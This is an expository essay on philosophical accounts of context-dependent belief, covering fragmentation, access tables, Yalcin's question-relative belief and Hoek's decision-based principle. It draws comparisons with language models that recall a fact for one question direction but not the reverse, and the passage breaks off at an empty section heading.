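# Question-relative belief and in-between belief as alternatives to fragmentation, in people and in language models

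## What is context-dependent belief, and how do stored fragments explain it?

Context-dependent belief is belief that guides what someone says or does in some settings but not in others, although the person has neither learned nor forgotten anything in between. One philosophical explanation, *fragmentation*, divides a believer's information into separate bodies, called fragments, that come into use under different conditions. Seth Yalcin makes belief relative to a question, and Eric Schwitzgebel treats it as a cluster of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think and feel, that a person can match in part. All three accounts were first applied to people, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now show a similar pattern when they give a fact in reply to one question and miss it in reply to another.

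*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a fictional man, Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he tries to remember it and can't. Most people will have been in his position.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the same lopsidedness in language models. For example, a model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to answer which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put ten questions about each to 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer and had it either complete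 the sentence or answer a question. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four ordinary questions, two in each direction. But the effect of direction does not depend on these definitions. Models did worse on reverse questions (which band?) than on direct ones (which club?), and this disadvantage disappeared when they could pick the answer from a list.

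Picking an answer from a list is not entirely comparable to answering an open question, because the list may supply information. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. Egan holds that the two questions require exactly the same information. Aronowitz (2023), in a review of *The Fragmented Mind*, argues that the question containing the name provides information that the open question does not, so someone who knows less can still answer it correctly. This objection largely does not apply to Jack's case, because each of his questions gives one half of the pair and asks for the other. The same is true of the direct and reverse questions about Oasis.

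### The possible-worlds model

The classical model of belief cannot account for Jack. It starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A proposition, the thing someone believes, is the set of worlds in which it is true. A belief state is the set B of worlds that the believer has not ruled out. Someone believes a proposition p when p is true in every world in B, that is, when B ⊆ p.

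The model implies closure, the principle that whoever believes something also believes what follows from it. If q follows from p, then q is true in every world where p is true, so p ⊆ q. Together with B ⊆ p, this gives B ⊆ q. The same holds for several premises. If B lies inside both p and q, it lies inside their overlap, and so inside anything that follows from the two together.

It also implies that anyone who leaves at least one world open has consistent beliefs. Someone who believed both p and not-p would need a B that lies inside two sets with no world in common. Only the empty set does, and because it lies inside every proposition, this person would believe everything.

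According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, ordinary thinkers have neither *logical omniscience*, which is knowledge of every necessary truth, nor *deductive omniscience*, which is knowledge of everything that follows from what one believes. Elga and Rayo illustrate this by asking whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, which is enough to settle the question, but many of them still take a while to answer. Egan gives an example that involves action. When the power went out during a thunderstorm and the television went dark, a friend of his decided to check email instead and went upstairs to switch on the computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity and that the house had none.

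Egan thinks the trouble with the classical model is its assumption that one object explains everything a believer does. Closure and consistency could be treated as harmless idealisations, much as physicists ignore friction. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and on the classical model each person always steers by a single map. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, notes that Bayesian models share this feature. They replace the set of worlds with degrees of probability but still use one probability function per person. Lucille's two answers require different functions, because a single function either gives a high probability to Gretl or does not.

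### Lewis's street and railway

The fragmentation answer goes back to David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), which uses Lewis himself as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true. On the classical model, B, the set of worlds compatible with his beliefs, would have been empty and he would have believed everything, which he plainly did not.

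Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment is consistent and can be modelled as a set of possible worlds. In the worlds of the first, the street and railway both run east–west, and in the worlds of the second, both run north–south.

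Lewis proposed that something is true according to the whole system if it is true according to at least one fragment. Closure then holds for inferences from a single premise, because the premise and everything that follows from it sit in the same fragment. It can fail for inferences from two premises, because the premises may come from different fragments. That is why Lewis believed each of his three claims but never their absurd conjunction. Once the fragmentation ended, he immediately came to think that Nassau Street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

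Egan describes the behaviour that would go with such a state. When someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them. Egan argues that Lewis acted sensibly on one consistent picture in some places and on another elsewhere. In his view, a single map that was allowed to contain contradictions, for instance by adding impossible worlds to the set, would instead describe someone who went about Princeton as if its geometry were impossible, choosing directions at random or consulting books on strange logics.

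### Access tables

A model of a divided mind has to record both the fragments and when each one is in use. Imagine a second Lewis who uses the east–west map on the train and the north–south map on the street. He has the same two fragments as the first Lewis but behaves quite differently.

Elga and Rayo do this with an access table, a list that pairs each condition with the information available in it. They introduce the idea through telephone books. In the early 1980s hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which sorted entries by number. A reverse phone book contains exactly the same listings as the ordinary one, but it lets a hacker find the name behind a number at once, where the ordinary book would require a search through hundreds of pages. Jack's memory resembles the ordinary book:

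| Condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

"Available" here means immediately available. Given Jack's desires, we can use the table to predict that in each condition he will do what would satisfy those desires if the information in that row were true. He can direct a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he cannot greet her by name through the door of 23-H. This doesn't require that the information was already written out in his head. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only that their books ship quickly, whether from a warehouse or from a press that prints on demand.

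The rows can also conflict. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but just as confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. If she were uncertain, we would expect her to hesitate, and she does not. Saying that she believes both things is at best incomplete, because that description would fit a second witness, who sketches beards and picks out beardless men, equally well. A table with one row for line-ups and one for sketches distinguishes the two witnesses.

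It is harder to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If every occasion had its own row, the table would just list the behaviour it should explain, as critics of fragmentation have objected. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to capture as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. Rows that specify only places and times are not enough, as Egan shows with an example adapted from Robert Stalnaker. Ron plays expert chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He draws on two bodies of information at the same place and time, so the conditions must also include what he is doing.

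### What is available and what is stored

Philosophers defend two claims under the name "fragmentation". The modelling claim is that an access table, or something like it, correctly describes which information a believer can use when. The storage claim is that the mind keeps its beliefs in separate stores. Lewis left the matter open, writing that a body of beliefs might not appear all at once because of either how it is stored or how it is used. Elga and Rayo make only the modelling claim. They don't require the rows of their tables to match parts of the mind, and they would be willing to give the same table to two creatures from different planets whose minds work in entirely different ways.

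Either claim can be true without the other. An ordinary phone book is a single store with one copy of each listing, yet it gives easy access for one purpose and not for another. Schwarz argues in a blog post, *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, that beliefs in different parts of the brain count as fragmented only if the division shows up in behaviour. Aronowitz adds that some questions make sense only on one of the two readings. If fragments are real stores, we can ask when a new fragment forms, and it might form even though its contents contradict nothing else in the mind. If fragments are a way of describing behaviour that no single body of information explains, such a harmless fragment is impossible by definition.

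Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), defend the storage claim. They oppose it to the "Web", the view that a person has a single database of beliefs, without duplicates, in which every change adjusts all the rest to keep the whole consistent. In its place they put five theses:

- Isolation: the mind stores information in distinct data structures, the fragments, and can access each independently.
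- Inconsistency: a contradiction inside one fragment sets off a revision, while a contradiction between two fragments need not.
- Locality: revision normally takes place in one fragment at a time.
- Redundancy: different fragments may hold copies of the same belief.
- Multiple Resistance: the beliefs that are hardest to change are those with the most copies.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw their evidence from experimental psychology, including studies of animals. A dog learns in one room that food follows a bell. In a second room, the experimenter rings the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again without any retraining. Psychologists call this renewal and have also found it in people. In one study it occurred even after as many as 160 trials of unlearning, though Bendaña and Mandelbaum do not present that figure as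 a result about people. They infer that the unlearning changed one copy of the association and left another intact. The result is robust, but it concerns conditioning, and it bears on belief only if beliefs behave like conditioned associations.

A 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert comes closer to belief proper. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the next message withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90% of the people who had read the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas in their answers. One participant, asked why the fire spread so quickly, wrote that oil fires are hard to put out. Yet more than 90% could report the correction when asked. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's reading, participants drew on one fragment to answer questions about causes and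 another to answer questions about corrections. This reading assumes, as they openly state, that whatever a person relies on in earnest reasoning counts as a belief.

In a study of repetition, Fazio and colleagues found that reading "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made people more likely to accept the sentence later, even if they could correctly name the skirt when asked. In studies of *choice blindness*, experimenters secretly swap a person's answer for its opposite, and many people then defend the view they had rejected a moment earlier. Bendaña and Mandelbaum credit these participants with both views. They argue that having no settled view wouldn't explain why people's survey answers are usually steady.

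Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess, and the improvement was larger after three weeks. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this to show that the guesses drew on different fragments. This is weaker evidence than the warehouse fire result, because two noisy readings of a single store would also have partly independent errors, and averaging would cancel some of them.

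The most direct support for separate stores may be an experiment on how people add to a memory. Hupbach and colleagues had participants memorise twenty objects from a blue basket, and later a second set of objects on a table. Participants who learned the second set in the original room, after a reminder of the first session, later misremembered many of the table objects as coming from the basket but hardly ever made the opposite mistake. Those who learned it in a new room, with a new experimenter and no reminder, made few mistakes, equally in both directions. One would expect this asymmetry if the reminder opens an existing fragment and the new objects go into it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum build on results like this one to propose a wider hypothesis, which they call speculative, that new surroundings open new fragments and that the mind searches for fragments by headings, which in the first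 instance name places.

Multiple Resistance has less support. People will accept from experts that 2 + 2 need not equal 4 in some algebras, but hardly anyone will accept an expert's word that they are stupid or wicked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that this is because beliefs about oneself have copies in nearly every fragment. This resistance is familiar, but their explanation of it is a conjecture.

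They also concede that they see no important difference between two databases that a person can use only one at a time and a single database of which the person can reach only half. They say they have no idea what evidence could decide between bad organisation and bad search. So the storage claim goes beyond an access table mainly by predicting where a correction takes effect, which copies survive it, and when a new fragment forms.

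### What a language model is made of

A language model is a program that continues text. Its *weights* are numbers, billions of them in large models, that training has adjusted until the program predicts text well. Any facts the model has learned in training are stored in the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, which consists of a question and any instructions and earlier conversation. From the prompt, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its *internal activations*, which differ from one prompt to the next. It uses these to compute a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It then picks a token at random, according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce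 different *sampled answers*, and a setting called temperature makes the choice more or less varied. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question, at temperature 1, and required more than half of those they could grade to be correct.

The effect of a question is easier to isolate in a model than in a person. Questioning Jack may change his memory, but researchers can ask a model with fixed weights each question in a fresh conversation, unaffected by the earlier ones. If its answers to two questions differ reliably over many draws, the difference comes from the prompts. A model can also lengthen its own prompt by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call thinking. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could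 not recall directly.

Further training changes a model's weights, and it can change which prompts elicit a fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a test of a model before and after fine-tuning, which is additional training on example answers. On matched items from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the score on open questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8, while accuracy on multiple-choice versions barely changed. Aronowitz's objection applies to that comparison, since a multiple-choice question displays the right answer. But the paper also reports how highly the model ranked the first token of the correct answer when given no options, and that ranking hardly changed either. An access table for this model would lose an entry in the row for open questions and keep the one for multiple choice, but it would not show whether anything in the weights corresponds to the rows.

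## How can what someone believes depend on a question?

Dividing belief into fragments solves only part of the closure problem, because closure still holds within each fragment. Seth Yalcin, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks the fragmentation picture doesn't explain what makes some of a believer's information available to them while the rest is not. *Belief As Question-Sensitive* (Yalcin 2018) tries to explain this by treating belief as a relation between a believer, a question and an answer to that question.

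### Maps with a limited resolution

Yalcin starts from Ramsey's comparison of belief with a map. A map that places Oakland east of San Francisco and south of Berkeley also places Berkeley northeast of San Francisco, without any extra marks. We could turn the map into a list of sentences in many ways, and none of these lists would be the one the map really contains. Belief is similar on this picture. To find out what someone believes, we look at what they do and ask in which possible worlds that behaviour would tend to satisfy their desires. This method doesn't require a separate sentence in the head for each belief.

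Real maps have a limited resolution. A road map of California shows where Oakland is but not the colour of people's front doors. Yalcin argues that the possibilities in a realistic belief state are coarse in the same way. A possible world settles everything, including the colour of every door, but nobody distinguishes between alternatives that finely.

To represent this coarseness, he uses a partition, which divides the possible worlds into cells so that each world falls into exactly one. Worlds in the same cell differ only in ways that the believer is not currently distinguishing. Each cell corresponds to one complete answer to a question, so the partition can represent the question itself. "Is it raining in Topeka?" has two cells, one with all the worlds where it is raining there and one with all the others. A question in this sense may be hard to put into words, because it can cover many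 related matters that someone is looking into.

In an earlier version of the account, Yalcin used rain in Topeka to show what the classical model leaves out. Frank, who is setting off for Topeka, sees his umbrella and realises he doesn't know whether to expect rain there. Rem lives in Rotterdam and has heard of Topeka, but hasn't thought about it all year. Neither man has ruled out rain, so the classical model gives both a set of worlds that includes both rainy and dry ones. But Frank thinks it might be raining in Topeka, and it would be bizarre to say the same of Rem. On Yalcin's account, the difference is that only Frank has taken up the question.

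### The definition

A belief state is a function B that takes a question Q, understood as a partition, and returns B(Q), the set of cells of Q that the believer has not ruled out (the open cells). The function is partial, meaning it returns nothing for some questions, such as the question about Topeka in Rem's case.

A proposition p is *visible* relative to Q if every cell of Q lies either entirely inside p or entirely outside it. In other words, p is a union of cells, and so a complete or partial answer to Q. Someone believes p relative to Q if:

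- B(Q) is defined, so the believer has taken up the question;
- p is visible relative to Q;
- p is true in every world in the open cells, that is, ⋃B(Q) ⊆ p.

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, also require that what someone believes relative to a question be an answer to it. In *Mind & Language* (2026), a handout on question-sensitivity, Mandelkern states Yalcin's definition without the visibility condition and uses visibility only to sort a person's beliefs into two classes. The same beliefs are available to guide thought and action in both versions, but only Mandelkern's version counts the unavailable ones as beliefs.

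The definition does not require the answers to different questions to fit together, so it can describe Jack, who could say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but could not name the person in 23-H. "Which apartment does Beatrice Ogden live in?" divides the worlds by apartment, and "Who lives in 23-H?" divides them by name. If 23-H has only one occupant, the proposition that Beatrice Ogden lives there is a complete answer to both questions. Jack's state leaves only that cell open for the apartment question, but it leaves many cells open for the name question. Limited resolution does not explain his failure, because the answer he misses is visible relative to both questions. The function records that he has one answer and lacks the other, much as an access table would.

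### A card numbered from 1 to 12

Suppose that a card lying face down bears a whole number from 1 to 12, and leave aside all worlds in which there is no such card. "What is the number?" divides the remaining worlds into 12 cells, one for each number. "Is it even?" divides the same worlds into two cells, with six numbers in each. A proposition may be visible relative to both questions, to one of them or to neither:

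| Proposition | "What is the number?" | "Is it even?" |
|---|---|---|
| The number is even | Visible | Visible |
| The number is 8 | Visible | Invisible |
| The number is not 7 | Visible | Invisible |
| The number is greater than 6 | Visible | Invisible |
| The card is red | Invisible | Invisible |

"The number is not 7" is invisible relative to "Is it even?" because the odd cell contains some worlds where the number is 7 and others where it isn't. "The card is red" is invisible relative to both questions because every cell contains some worlds where the card is red and others where it is another colour.

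We form a visible proposition by choosing which cells to include, so a question with n cells makes 2ⁿ propositions visible. "What is the number?" has 12 cells, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, propositions. "Is it even?" has two cells, which gives only four: that the number is even, that it is odd, that it is even or odd (true in every world) and that it is both (true in none).

Now suppose Ana has learned only that the number is even. Relative to "What is the number?", her open cells are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and she believes every proposition that includes all six. Such a proposition may also include any, all or none of the six odd cells, so she has 2⁶ = 64 beliefs relative to this question, including that the number is not 7. Relative to "Is it even?", she has a single open cell, which contains the same worlds, but only two of the 64 propositions are visible: that the number is even, and the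 trivial proposition that it is even or odd. On the classical model, the same open worlds would mean the same beliefs, whereas on Yalcin's, Ana has 62 more available beliefs relative to the finer question.

Finer questions also require more information to answer. Yalcin measures a question's information potential in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of its number of cells. Rounded up, this is the smallest number of yes–no distinctions that could produce those cells. "Is it even?" has an information potential of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. "What is the number?" has log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits, which rounds up to 4. Three distinctions produce at most eight cells, but four can produce all twelve, for example whether the number is even, whether it is above 6, whether it is one of 1, 2, 7 and 8, and whether it is one of 3, 4, 9 and 10.

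This is the *encoding cost* of a question. It is the minimum complexity a believer's representation needs to tell all the cells apart, whatever form that representation takes. It doesn't describe how a brain stores anything.

Resolution can also vary from one region to another, as in a photograph with a sharp foreground and a blurred background. Someone who has decided that the number is even might then ask which even number it is, without distinguishing between the odd numbers. That gives seven cells, one for each even number and one for all the odd numbers, and requires 3 bits. "The number is greater than 6" is visible among the even numbers but not among the odd ones. Yalcin suggests that we might model an inquiry as a series of such steps, each dividing a smaller region more finely than the last.

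### Foreground and background belief

In his 2018 paper, Yalcin divides the propositions that are true throughout the open cells into *foreground* beliefs, which are visible, and *background* beliefs, which are invisible. Relative to "Is it even?", Ana has the background belief that the number is not 7.

Background belief preserves one attraction of the classical model by allowing people to believe things they have never considered. If a driver swerves hard to avoid a moose, it seems right to say he believed the moose was larger than a golf ball, even though he wasn't thinking about golf balls, because otherwise he would not have swerved so hard. On the map picture, he can have this belief and countless others without having a sentence in his head for each one. Animals can have beliefs too, because the picture makes no assumption about how they represent anything.

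Another attraction is that a single update can change many beliefs at once. Someone who comes to believe that they left their keys on the table usually also comes to believe that the keys aren't in their pocket. Kipper and colleagues accept that question-sensitive accounts keep this feature. In the card example, suppose Ana is considering "What is the number?" and learns that it is greater than 6. She closes the cells for 2, 4 and 6, which leaves 8, 10 and 12 open. A proposition now has to include only those three cells to be true throughout the open ones, so her foreground beliefs increase from 64 to 2⁹ = 512. But the definition guarantees this spread only within a question. If Ana has a separate view about whether the number is above 10, the definition doesn't require her to make that view consistent with her new beliefs.

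The account therefore keeps a restricted form of closure, which Yalcin calls *closure under visible consequence*. If someone believes p relative to Q, p entails q, and q is visible relative to Q, then they believe q relative to Q. The proof is the same as for the classical model. Closure fails when the consequence is invisible or when the question changes.

On this account, deducing something is largely a matter of moving to a question fine-grained enough to express both the premises and the conclusion. Suppose Ben believes that the number is even relative to "Is it even?", and that it is greater than 6 relative to "Is it greater than 6?". Neither question distinguishes 8, 10 and 12 from all the other numbers. To conclude that the number is one of these, he needs a question that combines the two and has four cells, one for each pair of answers. Once he has carried both beliefs over to that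 question, he needs no further step to reach the conclusion.

Yalcin suggests that people often fail to combine their beliefs because the combined question takes too many bits to encode. But Ben's combined question takes 2 bits, no more than his two separate questions take together, and a combined question never takes more bits than the sum of its parts. The number of bits can therefore explain such failures only if there is a limit on how much a person can encode at once. Twenty independent yes–no questions take 1 bit each when encoded separately, but someone who combined them would have to distinguish more than a million cells in a single state of mind. Yalcin himself remarks that we can see only so many distinctions at once, but he does not say what the limit is.

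Yalcin also worries that his account still gives people too many available beliefs. If someone has settled four independent yes–no matters, the combined question has 16 cells, of which one is open, so this person has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 foreground beliefs. In the earlier version of the account, he offers two replies. Perhaps realistic questions have half a dozen cells or fewer, which would allow at most 32 foreground beliefs each, though belief would then be radically fragmented. Or perhaps availability comes in degrees, so that the cells themselves are the most available propositions and others are less available the more logical steps it takes to build them from the cells. Kipper and colleagues reject closure under visible consequence for reasons that don't depend on these numbers.

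Making belief relative to questions does little to distinguish propositions that are true in the same worlds. The number on the card is 2 in exactly the worlds where it is an even prime, so Ana cannot believe that it is 2, relative to any question, without also believing that it is an even prime. *partition and visibility semantics* (2010), a blog post about an early version of Yalcin's account, considers a person who believes that she has two hands but lacks the concepts *even* and *prime*. The account implies that she believes she has an even prime number of hands. Necessary truths raise a similar problem, because they are true in every world. They are therefore visible relative to every question, and anyone who has taken up any question believes them. Yalcin regards this as a separate problem that needs its own solution. Mandelkern notes that equivalent propositions may at least bring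 different questions to mind, but agrees that the model does not help with belief in necessary truths.

### William III and the absent-minded detective

Two examples from Robert Stalnaker test the difference between foreground and background belief. In the first, William III of England believes that England will avoid war with France. It follows that England will avoid nuclear war with France. But William died in 1702, so it seems wrong to say he had a view about nuclear war.

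William's question is whether there will be a war. It divides the possibilities into two cells, peace and war, and only peace is open for him. The proposition that there will be no nuclear war is true throughout the peace cell. But that proposition is invisible on his question, because the war cell includes both nuclear and conventional wars. William therefore has, at most, a background belief that there will be no nuclear war.

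The second example is an absent-minded detective who believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. If only one person did it, it follows that the chauffeur didn't. Yet if the detective thought of the chauffeur, he might no longer be so sure about the butler. Relative to the question whether the butler did it, he leaves only the butler's cell open. The chauffeur is innocent in every world in that cell, but the question doesn't separate his innocence from his guilt, because the other cell contains both worlds where the chauffeur did it and worlds where someone else did. For the finer question, with separate cells for the butler, the chauffeur and neither, the detective's belief state has no value yet.

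Ben drew out a consequence of what he already believed, but the detective may change his mind when he considers the finer question. Yalcin's function allows him either to carry over his old answer and rule out the chauffeur, or to leave both the butler's and the chauffeur's cells open. The account does not predict which he will do. So a background belief may disappear as soon as someone raises the question that would bring it into the foreground.

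Stalnaker's own solution, as the blog post describes it, separates active from passive belief. He starts with the set of possibilities the believer recognises and picks the belief worlds from it. Someone passively believes a proposition if it follows from what they believe only with the help of worlds outside that set. The blog post objects that the detective would still actively believe that either the butler or the chauffeur did it, even though he has never thought of the chauffeur. Yalcin's account avoids this result because the disjunction is also invisible relative to the question of whether the butler did it.

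Mandelkern argues that examples like these may not justify all of Yalcin's framework. They concern what people are aware of, so we could keep the classical set of worlds and add that a belief report is true or false only if the person is aware of the relevant question. On that simpler model, "William believes that he will not fight a nuclear war" would be neither true nor false, but some people intuitively judge it false. Yalcin's framework can make it false, but only if William's state has a value for the question about nuclear war and leaves both answers open. That is hard to reconcile with the example, which seemed puzzling because William had never considered nuclear war. Cases where the believer is aware of all the alternatives would make it easier to motivate a state that gives different answers to different questions.

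### Belief as a best guess

Some philosophers think ordinary guesses provide such cases. Holguín argues that to think something is, roughly, to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, models this idea formally and illustrates it with a marble drawn at random from an urn of 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. If we ask what colour the marble is and want a single colour, the sensible answer is "I think it's blue". If we ask whether it is blue, the sensible answer is "I think it's not blue", because there is a 55% chance that it isn't. The two beliefs contradict each other, but each is reasonable relative to its own question, given the same evidence.

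Whether someone believes an outcome will happen depends on the alternatives to it as well as its probability. In an example from Mandelkern, Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery. If Billie has the other 550, it is natural to think Billie will win. If 550 different people have one ticket each, it is natural to answer "Susie" when asked who will win, although her chance is still 45%. In both cases, someone asked only "Do you think Susie will win?" would naturally answer no.

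Yalcin's definition allows for these patterns but does not predict them. It would also allow someone to leave only the yellow cell open. Holguín therefore adds that a rational person who leaves a cell open must also leave open every cell they consider more probable. A person may then believe that the marble is blue, or that it is blue or green, but not that it is green or red.

Jovićević's model calculates the strongest belief from the probabilities, the question and a number t, which is higher for more cautious believers. An answer qualifies if it is more than t times as probable as each of the alternatives it is compared with. A single colour is compared with each of the other colours. A combination of two colours is compared with pairs that are next to each other in order of probability, such as green and red. The strongest belief is the most specific answer that qualifies.

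With t = 1, blue wins, at 45% to 30% for green. With t = 1.6, blue would need more than 48%, so it falls short. But "blue or green" has a probability of 75%, and its strongest rival, "green or red", has 45%. Since 1.6 × 45% is 72%, the more cautious believer thinks that the marble is blue or green. If asked only whether the marble is blue, the same person has no opinion, because the probability that it isn't blue is 55%, which is less than 72%.

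It is debatable whether guesses like these are what philosophers call full beliefs. Jovićević takes no position on how the two are related, and Mandelkern raises the possibility that people's answers to such questions just reflect a mistake about probabilities. The model leaves out failures of memory. Jovićević keeps the probabilities fixed while the question changes, and sets aside cases like "dreamt", where the wording of a question may affect how probable an answer seems. Someone who gives both answers about the marble can notice the conflict and stand by both, because blue is the most likely colour but is still probably wrong. Jack has no such reason to keep both of his answers, and he will want to change one once someone reminds him who lives in 23-H.

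## Can relativity to questions explain action and failures of inference?

Most of the examples so far concern how people answer questions, but people also act on their beliefs when nobody has asked them anything, as when a driver swerves to avoid a moose. In 1991 Robert Stalnaker considered a question-relative model of belief and rejected it because he could not see how to extend it from answering questions to rational action in general. He wanted an account that would fit any agent, not only a computer program or a clerk whose job is to answer enquiries. Hoek (2022) quotes this objection in *Questions in Action* and tries to answer it.

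Hoek answers that decisions raise questions too. Someone shopping for a carbonara for four has to settle how many eggs it needs. They will buy half a dozen if they think it needs five, and a dozen if they think it needs eight. On Hoek's view, a belief guides only decisions that raise the question it answers.

### How a decision raises a question

Decision theorists describe a decision with a payoff table, which has a row for each option, a column for each possible state of the world, and a number in each box for how good the result would be. Hoek borrows an example from Richard Jeffrey, in which a guest chooses a wine without knowing what the host will serve. White wine is worth 1 with chicken or herring and −1 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken, 1 with beef and −1 with herring. The column headings divide the possible worlds into cells, so they form the question "What's for dinner?"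 in Yalcin's sense of a question.

More exactly, a decision *raises* a question Q if each option has a constant payoff within each cell of Q, so that a complete answer to Q settles how every option would turn out. "Is it herring?" doesn't qualify, because the answer "no" leaves open both chicken and beef, and red wine has a different payoff with each. "What's for dinner, and what colour are the plates?" qualifies, because its first part already settles the payoffs. A decision therefore raises every question that is fine enough to settle its payoffs, even if the question also covers other things.

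Hoek explains acting on a belief in terms of *dominance*. One option dominates another, given a proposition p, if it has a higher payoff in every world where p is true. On the classical principle, which goes back to Ramsey, someone who believes p tends to avoid options that are dominated given p, whatever the decision. On Hoek's narrower *inquisitive belief-action principle*, someone who believes A relative to a question Q tends, in any decision that raises Q, to avoid options that are dominated given A.

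### The half-remembered phone number

In Hoek's main example, Juliet comes home to a note saying that somebody called and sounded upset. The note includes a phone number, but it is smudged and she can read only the last four digits, 6300. She recognises Romeo's number at once and goes to his house. When nobody answers the door, she rushes to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and realises that she can't remember the last four digits.

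The classical principle has trouble explaining what Juliet does. If she believes that Romeo's number ends in 6300, she should finish dialling, and if she doesn't, she had no reason to go to his house. Hoek's explanation is that she faces the question "Whose number ends in 6300?" at home and "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" in the phone booth, and has an answer only to the first.

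Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, point out that this description of the decision at home doesn't fit Hoek's own definition. Someone else whose number also ends in 6300 might have called. The answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?" would then be the same as if Romeo had called, but going out would have a different payoff. Juliet's decision really turns on whether it was Romeo. They supply payoffs for a slightly simpler story, in which she chooses between going straight to the phone booth and staying at home:

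| | Romeo called | Romeo didn't call |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the phone booth | 5 | −1 |
| Stay at home | −20 | 0 |

If Romeo called, going is better for Juliet than staying, by 5 to −20. If nobody else's number ends in 6300, and Juliet knows this, the columns could just as well be labeled "Romeo's number ends in 6300" and "Romeo's number doesn't end in 6300". Relative to the question of whether Romeo's number ends in 6300, Juliet believes that it does, so she goes.

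In the booth, her options are the numbers she could dial. We can draw up a similar table for them, with 1 for reaching Romeo and 0 for failing to:

| | His number is 212-529-6300 | His number is 212-529-6301 | … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 212-529-6300 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Dial 212-529-6301 | 0 | 1 | … |
| … | … | … | … |

This decision raises the question "What is Romeo's number?" Juliet remembers the first six digits, which leaves 10,000 columns open, and no option is best in all of them. Her belief that the number ends in 6300 would single out one column, but she has that belief relative to a different question.

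Hoek treats "dreamt" in the same way. When people write the word in a letter, success depends on how "dreamt" is spelled, and they have an answer to that question. When they look for a word ending in "mt", whether replying "unkempt" would succeed depends on how "unkempt" is spelled, so the decision raises the much larger question of which English words end in "mt". If the only options were to reply "dreamt" or give up, the spelling of "dreamt" would settle the outcome of both, and Hoek's principle would predict the right reply. That prediction seems correct, because the choice itself supplies the word.

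### Why it isn't enough to weaken closure

Hoek argues that any account of deduction must explain both why it is useful and why people can fail at it. Suppose that p entails q and that someone acts on p in every decision. Every p-world is a q-world, so an option that is worse than another in every q-world is also worse in every p-world. This person therefore already avoids the option, and behaves exactly like someone who believes q. Even if we gave up closure as a rule about belief, the classical principle would still predict that people act as if their beliefs were closed, so drawing the inference would make no difference to what they did.

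Real people do not behave like this. Hoek cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which one group of Arizona students estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit and another group estimated the number in Michigan. The median estimates were 200 for the city and 100 for the state that contains it. Because the groups were separate, the result doesn't show that any one student gave inconsistent answers. But Hoek imagines a student, Mandy, who might have done so. She guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. When someone mentions Detroit, she exclaims that the city alone had over 200, so Michigan's figure must be much higher.

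The classical principle implies that Mandy's belief about Detroit should have stopped her from guessing 150. Hoek's principle allows the guess, because the guess raised a question about Michigan and her belief answered one about Detroit. Once she has connected the two questions, she will give a better answer the next time someone asks about Michigan. She can then use what she already knew in more decisions, though she has learned no new facts about murders.

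### Parts of questions

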